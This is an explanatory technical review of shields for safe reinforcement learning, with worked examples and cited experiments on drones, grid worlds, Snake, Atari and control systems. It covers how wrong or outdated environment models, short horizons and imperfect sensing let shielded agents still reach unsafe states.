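# Safety violations by reinforcement-learning shields with inaccurate environment models

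## What a shield guarantees, and how a wrong model undoes it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many attempts, called episodes, the agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as it can. The agent has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions are unsafe, such as those that crash a drone. Penalties for crashing help, but Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may choose an unsafe action even after it has finished exploring.

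Before an action takes effect, a shield checks it against a safety specification, which states what must not happen, and a model of the environment, which describes what each action can lead to. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of acceptable actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is too risky. The method comes from formal verification, the part of computer science in which people prove that a system meets its specification. The proof covers the model, so it applies to the real environment only as far as the two agree. Where they differ, a shielded agent can still reach an unsafe state, an event called a residual violation.

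### From a model to a set of allowed actions

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid map. In the cell just west of a building, the drone can choose to fly north. With probability p it moves one cell north, and with probability 1 − p a south-west wind pushes it diagonally into the building.

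Designers usually write the safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "the tank never overflows" or "a valve, once opened, stays open for three seconds". Any breach of a safety specification shows up after finitely many steps. A standard construction merges the specification with the model so that any breach means entering one of a set of unsafe states.

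*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), one of the field's founding papers, treats the environment as an opponent. Its shield ignores probabilities and considers only which states each action can lead to, letting the opponent pick among them. The computation works backwards from the unsafe states, which it marks as dangerous. It then adds every state in which the opponent can answer each of the agent's actions with a move to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of them, at least one action keeps the agent inside the region whatever the environment does, and the shield allows all such actions and no others. In the drone example, the cell beside the building becomes dangerous in the first pass because both actions modelled there, north and east, can take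 the drone into the wall. Later passes add cells from which the wind can force a crash in two or three steps.

A shield of this type guarantees that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, provided the model is right. A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows how directly this guarantee depends on the numbers in the model. The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank. If the real valve lets in 3 litres a second, the shield still permits opening it at 93 litres, and the tank can gain 9 litres and overflow, even though the shield was computed correctly from its model.

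Many tasks have no winning region at all. A drone that shares the air with erratic traffic cannot rule out a collision, and any sensor may fail. A probabilistic shield therefore keeps the probabilities and accepts a limited risk. It needs two settings, a horizon h (the number of future steps over which it checks safety) and a threshold (the highest risk it tolerates). Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of taking action a in state s as

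risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, P is the model's transition probability, and m(s′, h − 1) is the smallest probability, over all policies, of reaching an unsafe state within the remaining h − 1 steps. The value of m is 1 in an unsafe state. In any other state it is 0 when no steps remain, and the computer fills in the rest one step at a time. The shield allows the actions whose risk does not exceed the threshold. If there are none, it needs a fallback action, and Pranger and Könighofer's pre-shield falls back on the least risky actions available.

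The definition of an action's risk assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, which a reward-seeking agent has no reason to do. It includes a horizon because almost any small risk, repeated forever, becomes a certainty. Designers set the horizon to, say, the mission time or the expected battery life.

An absolute shield depends only on which successor states the model includes, not on their probabilities. It treats a gust into the wall the same way whether the probability is 1% or 40%, because the gust is possible in both cases. A probabilistic shield also needs the right probabilities.

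### A 1% risk that is really 4%

For example, the drone might enter a narrow passage that is five steps long and in which it cannot turn back. At each step, there is a 4% chance that a gust throws it against the wall, but in the model the chance is 1%. The shield has a horizon of five steps and a threshold of 10%.

The shield uses the model to compute a risk of 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and lets the drone enter. The true risk is 1 − 0.96⁵, or 18.5%, nearly twice the limit. A smaller error in the model could also have led the shield to allow a passage that exceeds the limit. A true risk of 3% a step would have given 14.1% over the passage, though 2% would have given 9.6%, just inside the limit.

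The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distance between the model's and the world's next-state distributions is at most α in every state, then the predicted and true probabilities of a violation within n steps differ by at most n × α. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove the central step by induction, showing that the error in the distribution over states after t steps is at most the error after t − 1 steps plus α. This result applies to violations if we treat an unsafe state as one that the run never leaves, because "a violation within n steps" is then an event about the state at step n. In the passage, the model and the world disagree at each step only about the gust, so the distance is 3 percentage points. The bound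 over five steps is therefore 5 × 3 = 15 points, and the real gap is 13.6.

The linear bound is slightly too large because it charges the full error at every step, even for runs on which the model and the world have already parted. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track the overlap of the two distributions instead. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − α of the overlap, so after n steps the gap is at most 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, which comes to 14.1 points here. (At one point Goodall and Belardinelli's appendix arrives at half the linear bound, n × α / 2. The passage is a counterexample, since half of 15 is 7.5, so n × α is the form to use.)

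The bound can also be used to work out how accurate a model has to be. The predicted 4.9% was 5.1 points below the 10% limit, so over five steps the shield could tolerate a model error of about one point per step. Longer horizons require much greater accuracy. Goodall and Belardinelli run their shield on Atari games with a look-ahead of 30 steps and an error allowance of 9 points, so their theorem requires the error to be no more than 0.3 points per step in every state. They call this assumption "quite strong" and suggest that it may only need to hold in the states that matter for safety.

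Suppose the model omits the gust. Its error, measured by total variation distance, grows only slightly, from 3 points a step to 4. But the predicted risk is now zero at every horizon, so the action passes every threshold, even a threshold of zero. It also passes an absolute shield, which would have blocked it if the model had given the gust any nonzero probability. With the 1% model, a designer could have kept the drone out of the passage by lowering the limit to 4%, but no setting can make up for a missing successor. Such an omission is also the worst case for an error of a given size. Lobel and Parr show that their bound cannot be improved by constructing a pair of models in which one stays in a good state forever and the other leaves it with a small probability at each step.

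Sampling can easily miss a transition that the model omits. If the gust strikes on 4% of steps, the chance of never seeing it in 20 trials is 44%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no number of samples can prove by itself that a transition is absent. The proof also needs an assumption from outside the data, either that the set of possible successors is known or that no real transition is rarer than some minimum probability.

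### The parts that can be wrong

A shield can fail to match the world in eight places: the possible successor states, their probabilities, the description of the state, the safety labels, the horizon, the behaviour of other agents, sensing and timing, and the fallback action. The horizon and the fallback action are settings of the shield, but each depends on an assumption about the environment and fails in the same way if that assumption is wrong.

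The state description is inadequate when it leaves out a feature that affects risk. Designers omit some features on purpose because a smaller model is quicker to solve, and for a drone the temperature or the delivery address may well be irrelevant to collisions. But if the parcel's weight changes how far the wind carries the drone, a model without it treats situations with different risks as the same state, and no single probability is right for all of them. The function that turns each observation into a model state can also be wrong. Users of TempestPy, the software library that Pranger and Könighofer present, normally have to write this function themselves, and a mistake in it makes the shield look up the risk of the wrong state.

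Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the agent out of every state labeled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. They add that it cannot protect against an unsafe state that the model labels as safe.

A shield's horizon can be too short even when its model of each step is perfect. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot that looks two steps ahead. It avoids one vat of acid, then steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another vat beyond its two-step horizon. A longer horizon would reveal the second vat, but any errors in the model's probabilities would accumulate over more steps.

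Other agents are hard to describe in a transition table, and one solution is to assume the worst about them. In a demonstration with two drones, Könighofer and colleagues model the second drone as if it were trying to cause a collision. The guarantee then holds whatever the second drone does, as long as it makes only moves the model allows. If it flies two cells in a step where the model allows one, it can break the guarantee.

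Sensing and timing matter because the basic theory assumes that the shield receives the exact state at every step. Könighofer and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, and they describe shields for partly observable environments. The assumption also fails if a position reading arrives one step late, because the shield then identifies the safe actions for a cell that the drone has already left.

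The fallback matters because it takes over when things are already going badly. It may be a fixed action such as braking or landing, the least risky action available, or, as in Goodall and Belardinelli's method, a second policy learned from the model. If the model predicts that a car can stop in one step when it actually needs three, the car will brake too late every time.

### Whether a wrong model counts against the shield

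Researchers disagree about how to interpret a crash caused by a wrong model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, any run in which the environment does something the model rules out counts as a win for the shield. This lets them prove that a violation occurs only after the model has turned out to be incorrect. On this view, a crash means that an assumption failed and the model needs repair, but the theorem still holds. Könighofer and colleagues agree, writing that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model".

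Making the guarantee conditional on the model separates the proof from the modelling, so different people can check each. It also provides a clear test of an absolute shield's model, because a single logged transition that the model does not contain proves the model wrong. An incorrect probability is harder to detect, since a single gust looks the same whether its probability was 1% or 4%. But a conditional theorem gives no information about how often its condition holds. And for an agent that sees only the pixels of a video game, there may be no trustworthy model on which to base the condition.

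Goodall and Belardinelli start from that second situation, with a shield that learns its model while the agent trains. They give up strict guarantees and aim to keep the cumulative number of violations low during training and deployment. They compare this count with those for the same learning algorithm without a shield and for a version that learns from penalties. People near the machine care about this count, and it allows comparison between methods that share no assumptions. However, it depends on the agent and the environment. An agent that seldom goes near danger will record few violations even with a poor shield, and the same shield may do much worse once the agent discovers that the reward lies close to danger.

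For shields with learned or estimated models, such counts are often the main evidence. They need careful interpretation because a violation can have causes other than a wrong model.

### How to read a violation count

The first of these causes is permitted risk. A probabilistic shield with a perfect model lets some violations through by design, and it can let through more than its threshold suggests. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the model is accurate and the shield limits the probability of a violation to 10% over four steps. At each step the agent may take a safe action or one that fails with probability 10%. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could take only safe actions from then on. An agent that takes the risky action at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

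Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use such a shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They explain that it does not track the risks already taken, which keeps the computation manageable but means the agent may reach states where the guarantee no longer holds. Other designs are stricter. *RECREG* (2026) gives each step its own risk budget and hands control to a backup policy when the risk is too high. The whole run stays within the overall risk limit if the budgets add up to no more than that limit and the backup policy meets it from every starting state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees throughout learning by building safety information into the state, but the dynamics relevant to safety must be known.

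Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone on a grid where wind displaces it with a probability of 5%. They used a horizon of 20 steps and thresholds of 0, 3% and 5% for the permitted risk, and recorded fewer violations at lower thresholds.

Pranger and Könighofer give the clearest example of a shield that allows violations even though its model is probably accurate. Their toolkit MiniGridSafe, a set of small grid worlds, generates the shield's model automatically from the environment, so the two are "aligned by construction". In one world, the agent crosses slippery tiles beside lava and has a 10% probability of slipping. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents still had a small number of violations during training, averaged over five runs, while the unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout. A wrong model is unlikely to explain the shielded agents' violations, but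 the thresholds plausibly do. If an agent takes a 1% risk of falling once per episode, it will fall about ten times in a thousand episodes.

Other violations happen when the shield is absent or not yet useful. A designer without a model can let the agent explore, learn a model from the data and use that model to compute a shield, but Brorholt and colleagues object that nothing protects the agent while it collects the data. Goodall and Belardinelli's algorithm begins by filling its memory with random episodes, before it has a trained model, and they acknowledge that there are "few guarantees during early stage training". A total for the whole of training includes these early violations, so it is not comparable with a count taken after training. Some training schemes also let the agent explore actions that the shield forbids, and a violation on such a step is not evidence about the shield's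 model.

The best way to isolate model error is to train a second agent on the same schedule behind an exact-model shield, which is computed from the true environment with the same threshold and horizon. In the passage with the gusts, about 185 of a thousand flights would crash. The faulty model predicted 49, and the limit allows 100. Subtracting either figure from 185 understates the damage, because an exact-model shield would have kept the drone out of the passage and none of the 185 crashes would have happened there. This comparison is possible in a simulator, where the experimenter can read off the true probabilities, but not on a physical robot, where nobody knows them.

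## Hand-written models that were too simple, too short-sighted or out of date

The first shields for reinforcement learning used hand-written models. A complete model of anything much larger than a small grid would have been too big to solve, so the modelers left things out. The models also described the environment only as it was when they were written. Between 2017 and about 2023, researchers tried such shields in grid worlds, video games and simulated control systems. Several of the shields recorded no violations, but mostly in tests where the model matched the environment by design.

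### Models that err on the side of caution

The shield designed by Alshiekh and colleagues needs only an abstraction of the environment, a small automaton that follows the agent's actions together with coarse labels such as "level above 99 litres". The abstraction must accept every sequence of events that the real environment can produce, and it may also accept impossible ones. An extra sequence can only make the shield stricter, but a missing one, like the missing gust in the drone example, is a danger that the shield does not check for. A very simple model can therefore still be safe, provided that the simplifications only add sequences and never remove real ones.

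They tested the method on several tasks. In a 9 × 9 grid, a robot had to avoid the walls and never stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. A 15 × 9 grid also contained an opponent that circled the centre. The other tasks were a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. They report no violations under the shield, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

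These results confirm that the construction works, but they provide little evidence about the effects of model error. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the abstractions of both grid worlds as precise, and they generated the simulated tank from the same description as the shield. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen. The shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would have to rely on gauges.

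The hand-written model of the car has a wide safety margin, but a change in the car's handling could eliminate it. The car moves 3 pixels a step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees a step, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield receives a warning when a wall is less than 60 pixels away, which leaves ample room to turn. If the tyres lost grip and the car could turn by only 2.5 degrees a step, the radius would grow to about 69 pixels. A car heading straight for the wall would then hit it even if the shield ordered the sharpest possible turn at the first warning.

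The shield wins as soon as the environment departs from the model. In the water tank example, any such departure leads to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", in which every action counts as winning. A shield built this way blocks nothing from then on, so one freak sensor reading could end the protection for the rest of the run unless the designer adds a way to reset the shield.

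Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that somebody has to supply a model that describes, at least approximately, which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that a model is unavoidable if the allowed actions depend on the state, since there is otherwise no way to know which ones are allowed.

Later researchers objected that cautious abstractions block too much. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Zhu, Magill and colleagues wrote that finite abstractions of continuous systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. A shield that blocks too much also stops the agent from exploring and finding its best policy. The alternative was probabilistic shields, which accept a limited risk.

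### Simplified opponents

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) covers PAC-MAN and service robots, and models only what matters for safety. In PAC-MAN, the player collects food in a maze while ghosts give chase. Food affects the score but cannot catch the player, so the model needs only the maze, the positions of the player and the ghosts, and a probability for each route a ghost might take. One way to estimate these probabilities, described in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020), is to observe the opponents in a small maze and transfer the results to a larger one. The probabilities are then right only if the opponents behave the same way in both mazes.

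Size remained a problem. Könighofer and colleagues report that a shield of this type with a 10-step horizon took about six hours to compute on a standard laptop. The setting had four opponents, but the computation covered only one, and the program combined the results for several opponents during play.

Calculating the risk from each opponent separately can miss a trap. Suppose the player is about to enter a corridor, with one ghost following behind and another approaching from the far end. If there were only one ghost, the player could escape the first through the far end or the second by turning back, so the risk of entering is zero for each ghost. Adding or multiplying these risks, or taking the larger, still gives zero, even though the player may have no way out with both ghosts present.

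Let m₁(s) and m₂(s) be the smallest probabilities of being caught by each ghost alone from state s, and m(s) the smallest probability of being caught by either. Then m(s) is at least as large as the greater of m₁(s) and m₂(s), because no policy can do better against a ghost than the best policy for that ghost alone. But m₁(s) and m₂(s) give no upper limit on m(s), since the policy that escapes one ghost may run into the other. The combined shield can therefore allow a fatal move even when every probability in the single-ghost models is correct, because each model's description of the state leaves out the other ghost.

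Könighofer and colleagues avoided the six-hour computation by computing the shield during the game, which they call online shielding. They tested it on a two-player version of *Snake*, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to eat apples and loses by colliding. While the agent's snake travels down a corridor, the program builds a small MDP for the next crossing. This MDP covers the routes the opponent may take in the meantime and then follows both snakes for another 15 steps. At the crossing, the shield allows only the safest corridors. The agent lost no training games through collisions. After training, it won about 96% of its games with the shield, compared with about 54% for an unshielded agent.

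At each crossing, the opponent model assigned fixed probabilities to the opponent's next routes, based only on the opponent's position. An opponent that hunts the agent would also respond to the agent's position, but Könighofer and colleagues leave such behaviour outside the scope of their paper. Where the safest corridor carries no risk, the exact probabilities make no difference as long as the model includes every route the opponent can take. This may be why such a crude model was good enough.

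A more lenient setting would depend more heavily on the probabilities. In its general form, the shield allows a task t if

δ · risk(t) ≤ lowest risk available,

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that δ is 0.5. If one corridor is free of risk, the shield allows only corridors that are free of risk. If the safest corridor carries a risk of 30%, it also allows one with a risk of 60%. This rule ensures that the agent always has at least one option, but it permits the greatest risk in the most dangerous situations, which is also where an error in the opponent's probabilities can change which corridors pass.

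### Removing the shield after training

A shield also affects what the agent learns. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents for 270,000 steps with and without a shield, then let them play both ways. One agent earned its reward partly by cutting off the other snake, which meant getting dangerously close to it. Some shields, called "informed", gave the agent a 100-point penalty for every action they blocked. The thresholds below are the highest collision risk the shield tolerated during training.

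| Training | Wins in 1,000 games without a shield | Wins in 1,000 games with a shield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Shield, threshold 1% | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Informed shield, threshold 1% | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Informed shield, threshold 50% | 741 | 925 | 184 |

All four agents did about equally well with the shield, and none of their losses came from collisions. When the shield was removed, the agents trained with one won fewer games and violated safety more often than the agent trained without one. An agent that never collides never receives the penalty for a collision, so it can rate a dangerous action as highly as a safe one. Penalties for blocked actions only partly helped. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that these penalties were harder to learn from because they punish an action that might lead to a crash several steps later, rather than the action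 that causes it.

The violations in this experiment suggest that a wrong model could do more damage than its error alone would imply. An agent that a shield has protected throughout training may have learned little caution of its own to fall back on when the shield fails to block a dangerous action. The *Snake* experiments do not show violations caused by a wrong model or measure this effect directly, because they remove the whole shield instead of introducing an error into its model.

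Alshiekh and colleagues had already warned that a shield which replaces unsafe actions must stay active after training. In one of their schemes, the agent credits the unsafe action it chose with the reward earned by the safe replacement. The agent then has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, and its final policy may well include it.

### Looking too few steps ahead

Könighofer and colleagues list the fixed horizon among the limitations of online shielding, and recommend a horizon longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decision points. In *Snake*, computation time rose quickly as the horizon grew. Up to 17 steps, every computation finished within a second. At 20 steps the slowest took about three seconds, and close to 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds.

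If the computation is slow, the agent may reach the next crossing before the shield has finished computing which actions to block. Könighofer and colleagues therefore restrict the method to settings where the agent has an alternative such as waiting. This adds an assumption that the environment makes the alternative safe, but waiting is unsafe for a robot standing in the path of a vehicle.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues separated the effect of a short horizon from other sources of error. Their shield runs the real simulator forward for a limited number of steps to see what an action could lead to, instead of relying on a hand-written description of the game. It therefore cannot mispredict the movement of a ghost or a submarine. If the safety labels are also right, any remaining violations come from the short horizon.

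In *Seaquest*, for example, suppose that the submarine needs 40 steps to surface and the shield looks 10 steps ahead. While more than 10 steps' worth of oxygen is left, the simulator shows no violation and the shield allows the submarine to stay down. When the shield first detects the danger, the remaining oxygen is 30 steps short of what the submarine needs to surface. The hand-written shield of Alshiekh and colleagues isn't limited to a fixed horizon, because it calculates from the depth and the oxygen level when the submarine must start to rise. A rough model with an unlimited horizon can thus prevent a violation that an exact simulator with a short horizon detects too late.

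A shield's search horizon has to cover the time between the last action that could prevent a violation and the violation itself. This time depends on the hazard, so a horizon long enough to prevent collisions with nearby objects may be far too short to prevent running out of oxygen. The designer has to extend the search or, as in Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, work backwards from the unsafe states.

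### Not knowing the exact state

Even with a correct model and a sufficient horizon, a shield gives the wrong answer if it looks up the wrong state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent has incomplete information about the current state. Its shields use a partial model, which specifies which transitions are possible but not their exact probabilities.

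Such a shield keeps a list of all the states the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations. After every step, it adds the possible successors of each state on the list and removes those that contradict the new observation. It then allows only actions that are safe from every remaining state. For example, a drone in fog might be in either of two cells. If flying north is safe from one cell but hits a wall from the other, the shield blocks that move.

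The list does not protect the agent without a shield to block dangerous actions. An agent that only receives the list as an extra input knows more about where it might be, but it still has to learn from its own crashes which actions are dangerous there.

Partial observation also makes a missing transition more harmful. Suppose the model omits a gust that can push the drone one cell east. When the gust strikes, the drone's real cell may be missing from the shield's list of possible states. The shield then checks actions from the wrong cells, possibly for many steps, until an observation contradicts every state on the list. If the shield could see the drone's exact position, it would have the right cell again on the next step. Wrong probabilities do not cause this problem, because the list depends only on what the model treats as possible.

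### When the environment changes

Even a model that was right at first can go out of date. Zhu and colleagues studied control systems such as an inverted pendulum, a rod that tips over unless a controller keeps pushing it upright. They described each system by differential equations and trained a neural network to control it. They then searched for a much simpler program that imitates the network, and proved that the program is safe. The proof uses a function E of the state with three properties:

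- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the simple program is in control.

The program therefore can never leave the region where E is zero or negative, so it can never reach an unsafe state. The shield predicts the state the network's next action would lead to. If that state is outside the region, the simple program acts instead.

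In 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 steps each, the unshielded network violated the pendulum's limits 60 times. A network flying a quadcopter failed 182 times, and one controlling an oscillator failed 371 times. The shields prevented all of these failures.

The third property depends on the equations. If the pendulum becomes heavier, the same push has less effect, while gravity tips the rod over just as fast. If its mass rises from 1 kg to 1.3 kg, for instance, a given push produces about 23% less acceleration. The old shield would then predict the wrong next state for the network's action, and its fallback action would be too weak to have the effect established in the proof.

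Zhu and colleagues tested four changes, using larger networks they had trained in the original environments. The failures in the table are those of the network without a shield.

| Change | What becomes wrong in the old model | Failures | Interventions by the new shield | Time to build the new shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: pole 0.15 m longer | Dynamics | 3 | 8 | 239 s |
| Pendulum: 0.3 kg heavier | Dynamics | 77 | 8,748 | 581 s |
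| Pendulum: 0.15 m longer | Dynamics | 76 | 7,060 | 483 s |
| Self-driving car: new obstacle | Safety labels | 203 | 108,320 | 392 s |

In each case, Zhu and colleagues built a new shield from the changed equations or constraints, and it prevented the failures. Rebuilding took minutes, whereas training one of the larger networks had taken at least 25 minutes. The experiment supports rebuilding as a repair, but it does not measure how dangerous an outdated shield is, because they do not report how the old shields performed after the changes.

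Building a new shield when the environment changes also assumes that somebody notices the change and knows the new equations. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not examine what happens while the new shield is being built. The shield for the heavier pendulum took 581 seconds to build, and a controller that acts every hundredth of a second would make 58,100 decisions in that time.

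*Fear Field* measures what happens in that interval. A robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid with 16 holes, and each action normally moves it one tile. From episode 351 to episode 550 of 700, the world is slippery and each action moves the robot two tiles. The shield knows where the holes are and predicts the robot's next position with a small neural network. This model is learned rather than hand-written, but it becomes outdated in the same way.

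Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues repeated the test 50 times. The shielded robot never fell into a hole during the first 350 episodes. It began to fall in the episodes immediately after the change, when the shield was still predicting moves of one tile. The error was in the model's possible successors, because it gave each action a single outcome, which was now wrong. Permitted risk cannot explain the falls, because the world is deterministic and the shield has no risk threshold. The one-step horizon could have caused them only if the robot reached a tile from which every move ended in a hole.

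The shield repaired itself slowly because, after detecting a wrong prediction, it collected 1,000 steps of new data before retraining the network. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so the outdated model stayed in use for at least ten episodes, and more if falls cut them short.

The Fear Field method adds a safety margin for this period. It measures the distance between the robot's predicted and actual positions, and forbids every tile within that distance of a hole. In the slippery world the prediction is off by one tile, so the shield rejects any move whose predicted end point is within one tile of a hole. As long as the real end point is exactly one tile from the predicted one, the remaining moves cannot land the robot in a hole. The margin returns to zero after 800 steps of correct predictions.

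This argument works only if the next error is no larger than the last. The first slippery move is also unprotected, because the margin is zero until the shield observes an error.

The rate of unsafe states per test averaged 0.772% without a shield, 0.0156% with the ordinary shield and 0.0018% with Fear Field. The ordinary shield, though outdated, reduced the rate by a factor of about 50, and Fear Field's margin reduced it by a further factor of almost nine. These averages understate the ordinary shield's risk just after the change, when its violations were concentrated.

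With Fear Field, 60% of the trials had no violations. Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues attribute the violations in the other trials to retrained networks that were still not accurate enough. The margin also closed off the path that the robot had learned, and the robot took longer to find a new one.

In two of the 50 trials, the robot failed to recover when the world stopped being slippery. The network had not updated properly, so the robot kept entering unsafe states and therefore never gathered the data needed to correct the network.

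## Learned world models in grid worlds, Atari and simulated robots

In the Fear Field experiment, the shield was given the locations of the holes, and its network only had to predict the robot's next position. An agent that receives only camera images or a game screen needs a model that also infers from the pixels where things are and which situations are dangerous. Since 2021, researchers have built shields for such agents on world models. A world model is a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state changes after each action. It is trained on the agent's own experience, so nobody has to describe the environment by hand. But the shield then depends on several learned parts, any of which can be wrong: the image encoding, the predicted transitions, the safety labels and, in some designs, the fallback policy.

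### Checking actions in imagined futures

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced latent shielding, which extends Dreamer, a learning algorithm whose agent trains inside its own world model. The model's latent state has a deterministic part h, which summarises the past, and a random part z, which covers what h leaves uncertain. When a new image arrives, one network infers z from h and the image. A second network predicts z from h alone, and is trained to bring its prediction closer to the first network's output. The model can use this second network to simulate future steps without images, by repeatedly predicting z and computing the next h from the action.

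He and colleagues added a network that predicts whether a latent state violates the safety specification. The real environment reports after every step whether a violation has occurred, and the network learns from these reports. At each step, the shield then works as follows:

1. It encodes the latest observation as a latent state.
2. It imagines N futures of H steps each. Every future begins with the action the agent has proposed and continues with actions from the agent's own policy, plus a little random noise.
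3. It labels each imagined state. A future counts as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state.
4. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, it rejects the action and tries the others until it finds one that looks safe. If there is none, the agent acts at random.

Following the agent's policy saves computation because the shield ignores futures that the agent is unlikely to choose. However, the shield then measures the risk if the agent carries on as usual, not if it acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield can therefore reject a harmless action because the agent would probably do something dangerous next. If it rejects every action for this reason, the random fallback may pick the one that leads immediately to danger.

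### Violations on fixed and random grids

The first test was a grid world in which the agent sees a 64 × 64 pixel image and collects targets while avoiding red squares. It can move in four directions or stay still, and an episode lasts 500 steps. The layout was either the same in every episode or generated at random. He et al. compared their agent with an unshielded agent and one protected by the Bounded Prescience shield of Giacobbe et al., which looks ahead in the real simulator. They trained five agents of each type and averaged the results.

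| Grid | Violations | Learned shield | No shield | Simulator shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Per test episode | 0.30 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Fixed | Total in training | 1,262 | 2,306 | 0 |
| Random | Per test episode | 4.50 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Random | Total in training | 14,018 | 15,309 | 0 |

The simulator shield had no violations, so all these violations were avoidable. Moves in the grid are deterministic, and each of the shield's 20 imagined futures begins with the proposed action. With correct predictions and labels, a step into a red square would therefore have been unsafe in all 20. The remaining test violations must have come from an error in a learned part or from the random fallback. He and colleagues do not separate these causes.

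With the learned shield, the agent committed violations 15 times as often in tests on random grids as on the fixed grid. The unshielded agent's violations rose by the same factor, so the increase does not show that the model was worse on unfamiliar layouts. In both settings, the shielded agent had about 13% as many violations as the unshielded one. The shield was not solely responsible for this reduction. The training program replaced the agent's reward with a penalty whenever a violation occurred or the shield intervened, which probably made the agent's own policy more cautious too.

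The test counts are better evidence about the trained model than the training totals, which include early episodes run without the shield. He and colleagues explain that an untrained labelling network might mark every state as unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent from exploring and collecting the data needed to correct the labels. They therefore left the shield off for ten episodes, turned it on in every third episode until the 20th and in every second until the 30th, and kept it on after that. On the fixed grid, agents trained on this schedule earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

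The early episodes cannot account for all 14,018 training violations on random grids. The schedule leaves about 22 episodes, or 11,000 steps, without a shield, so at least about 3,000 violations happened while the shield was on. The actual number was probably much higher, because the agent would not have spent every unshielded step on a red square. The shield's threshold was also lenient at first, falling from 50% to 12.5% during training. With a correct model, even the 50% threshold would have blocked any direct step into a red square, because that step would have been unsafe in every future. But if the model is unsure and predicts danger in, say, only 40% of the futures, a lenient threshold can let an unsafe step through.

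Overall, shielded agents had 8% fewer training violations on random grids than unshielded agents, a difference of 1,291. This could easily be due to chance, because the unshielded agents' totals had a standard deviation of 4,686.

A learned shield also needs examples of what it should prevent. He and colleagues gave each agent's world model the same starting image and the same ten actions, then decoded the predictions into images. The model of the agent with the learned shield produced the most accurate images, though they compared the images only by eye. They suggest that the simulator-shielded agent's model did worse partly because the agent had never entered an unsafe state. They accept that an agent must visit unsafe states to learn what safety means, unless someone trains the model beforehand.

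### A car with unreliable controls

In the second test, a car drives towards a cliff and earns more reward the closer it gets without going over. The agent receives only two numbers, the distance to the edge and the car's speed, so it doesn't have to interpret images. At each step the controls may stick, which makes the car repeat its previous action.

With a 10% chance of sticking, none of the three Dreamer agents had any test violations. With a 50% chance, there were 0.18 violations per test episode with the learned shield, 0.22 with the simulator shield and 0.54 without a shield. He and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have captured the randomness better than the simulator shield did. But the difference between the two shields is much smaller than the standard deviations, which were 0.84 and 1.18. The simulator shield was also at a disadvantage because it could choose from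 only four levels of acceleration.

The simulator shield used exact dynamics, but its agents still averaged 80 violations in training when the controls stuck half the time. Agents averaged 92 with the learned shield and 158 without a shield. Most of the violations with the learned shield may therefore have had causes other than an inaccurate model. Even the difference of about 12 could have another cause, since the learned shield was off for the first 60 episodes.

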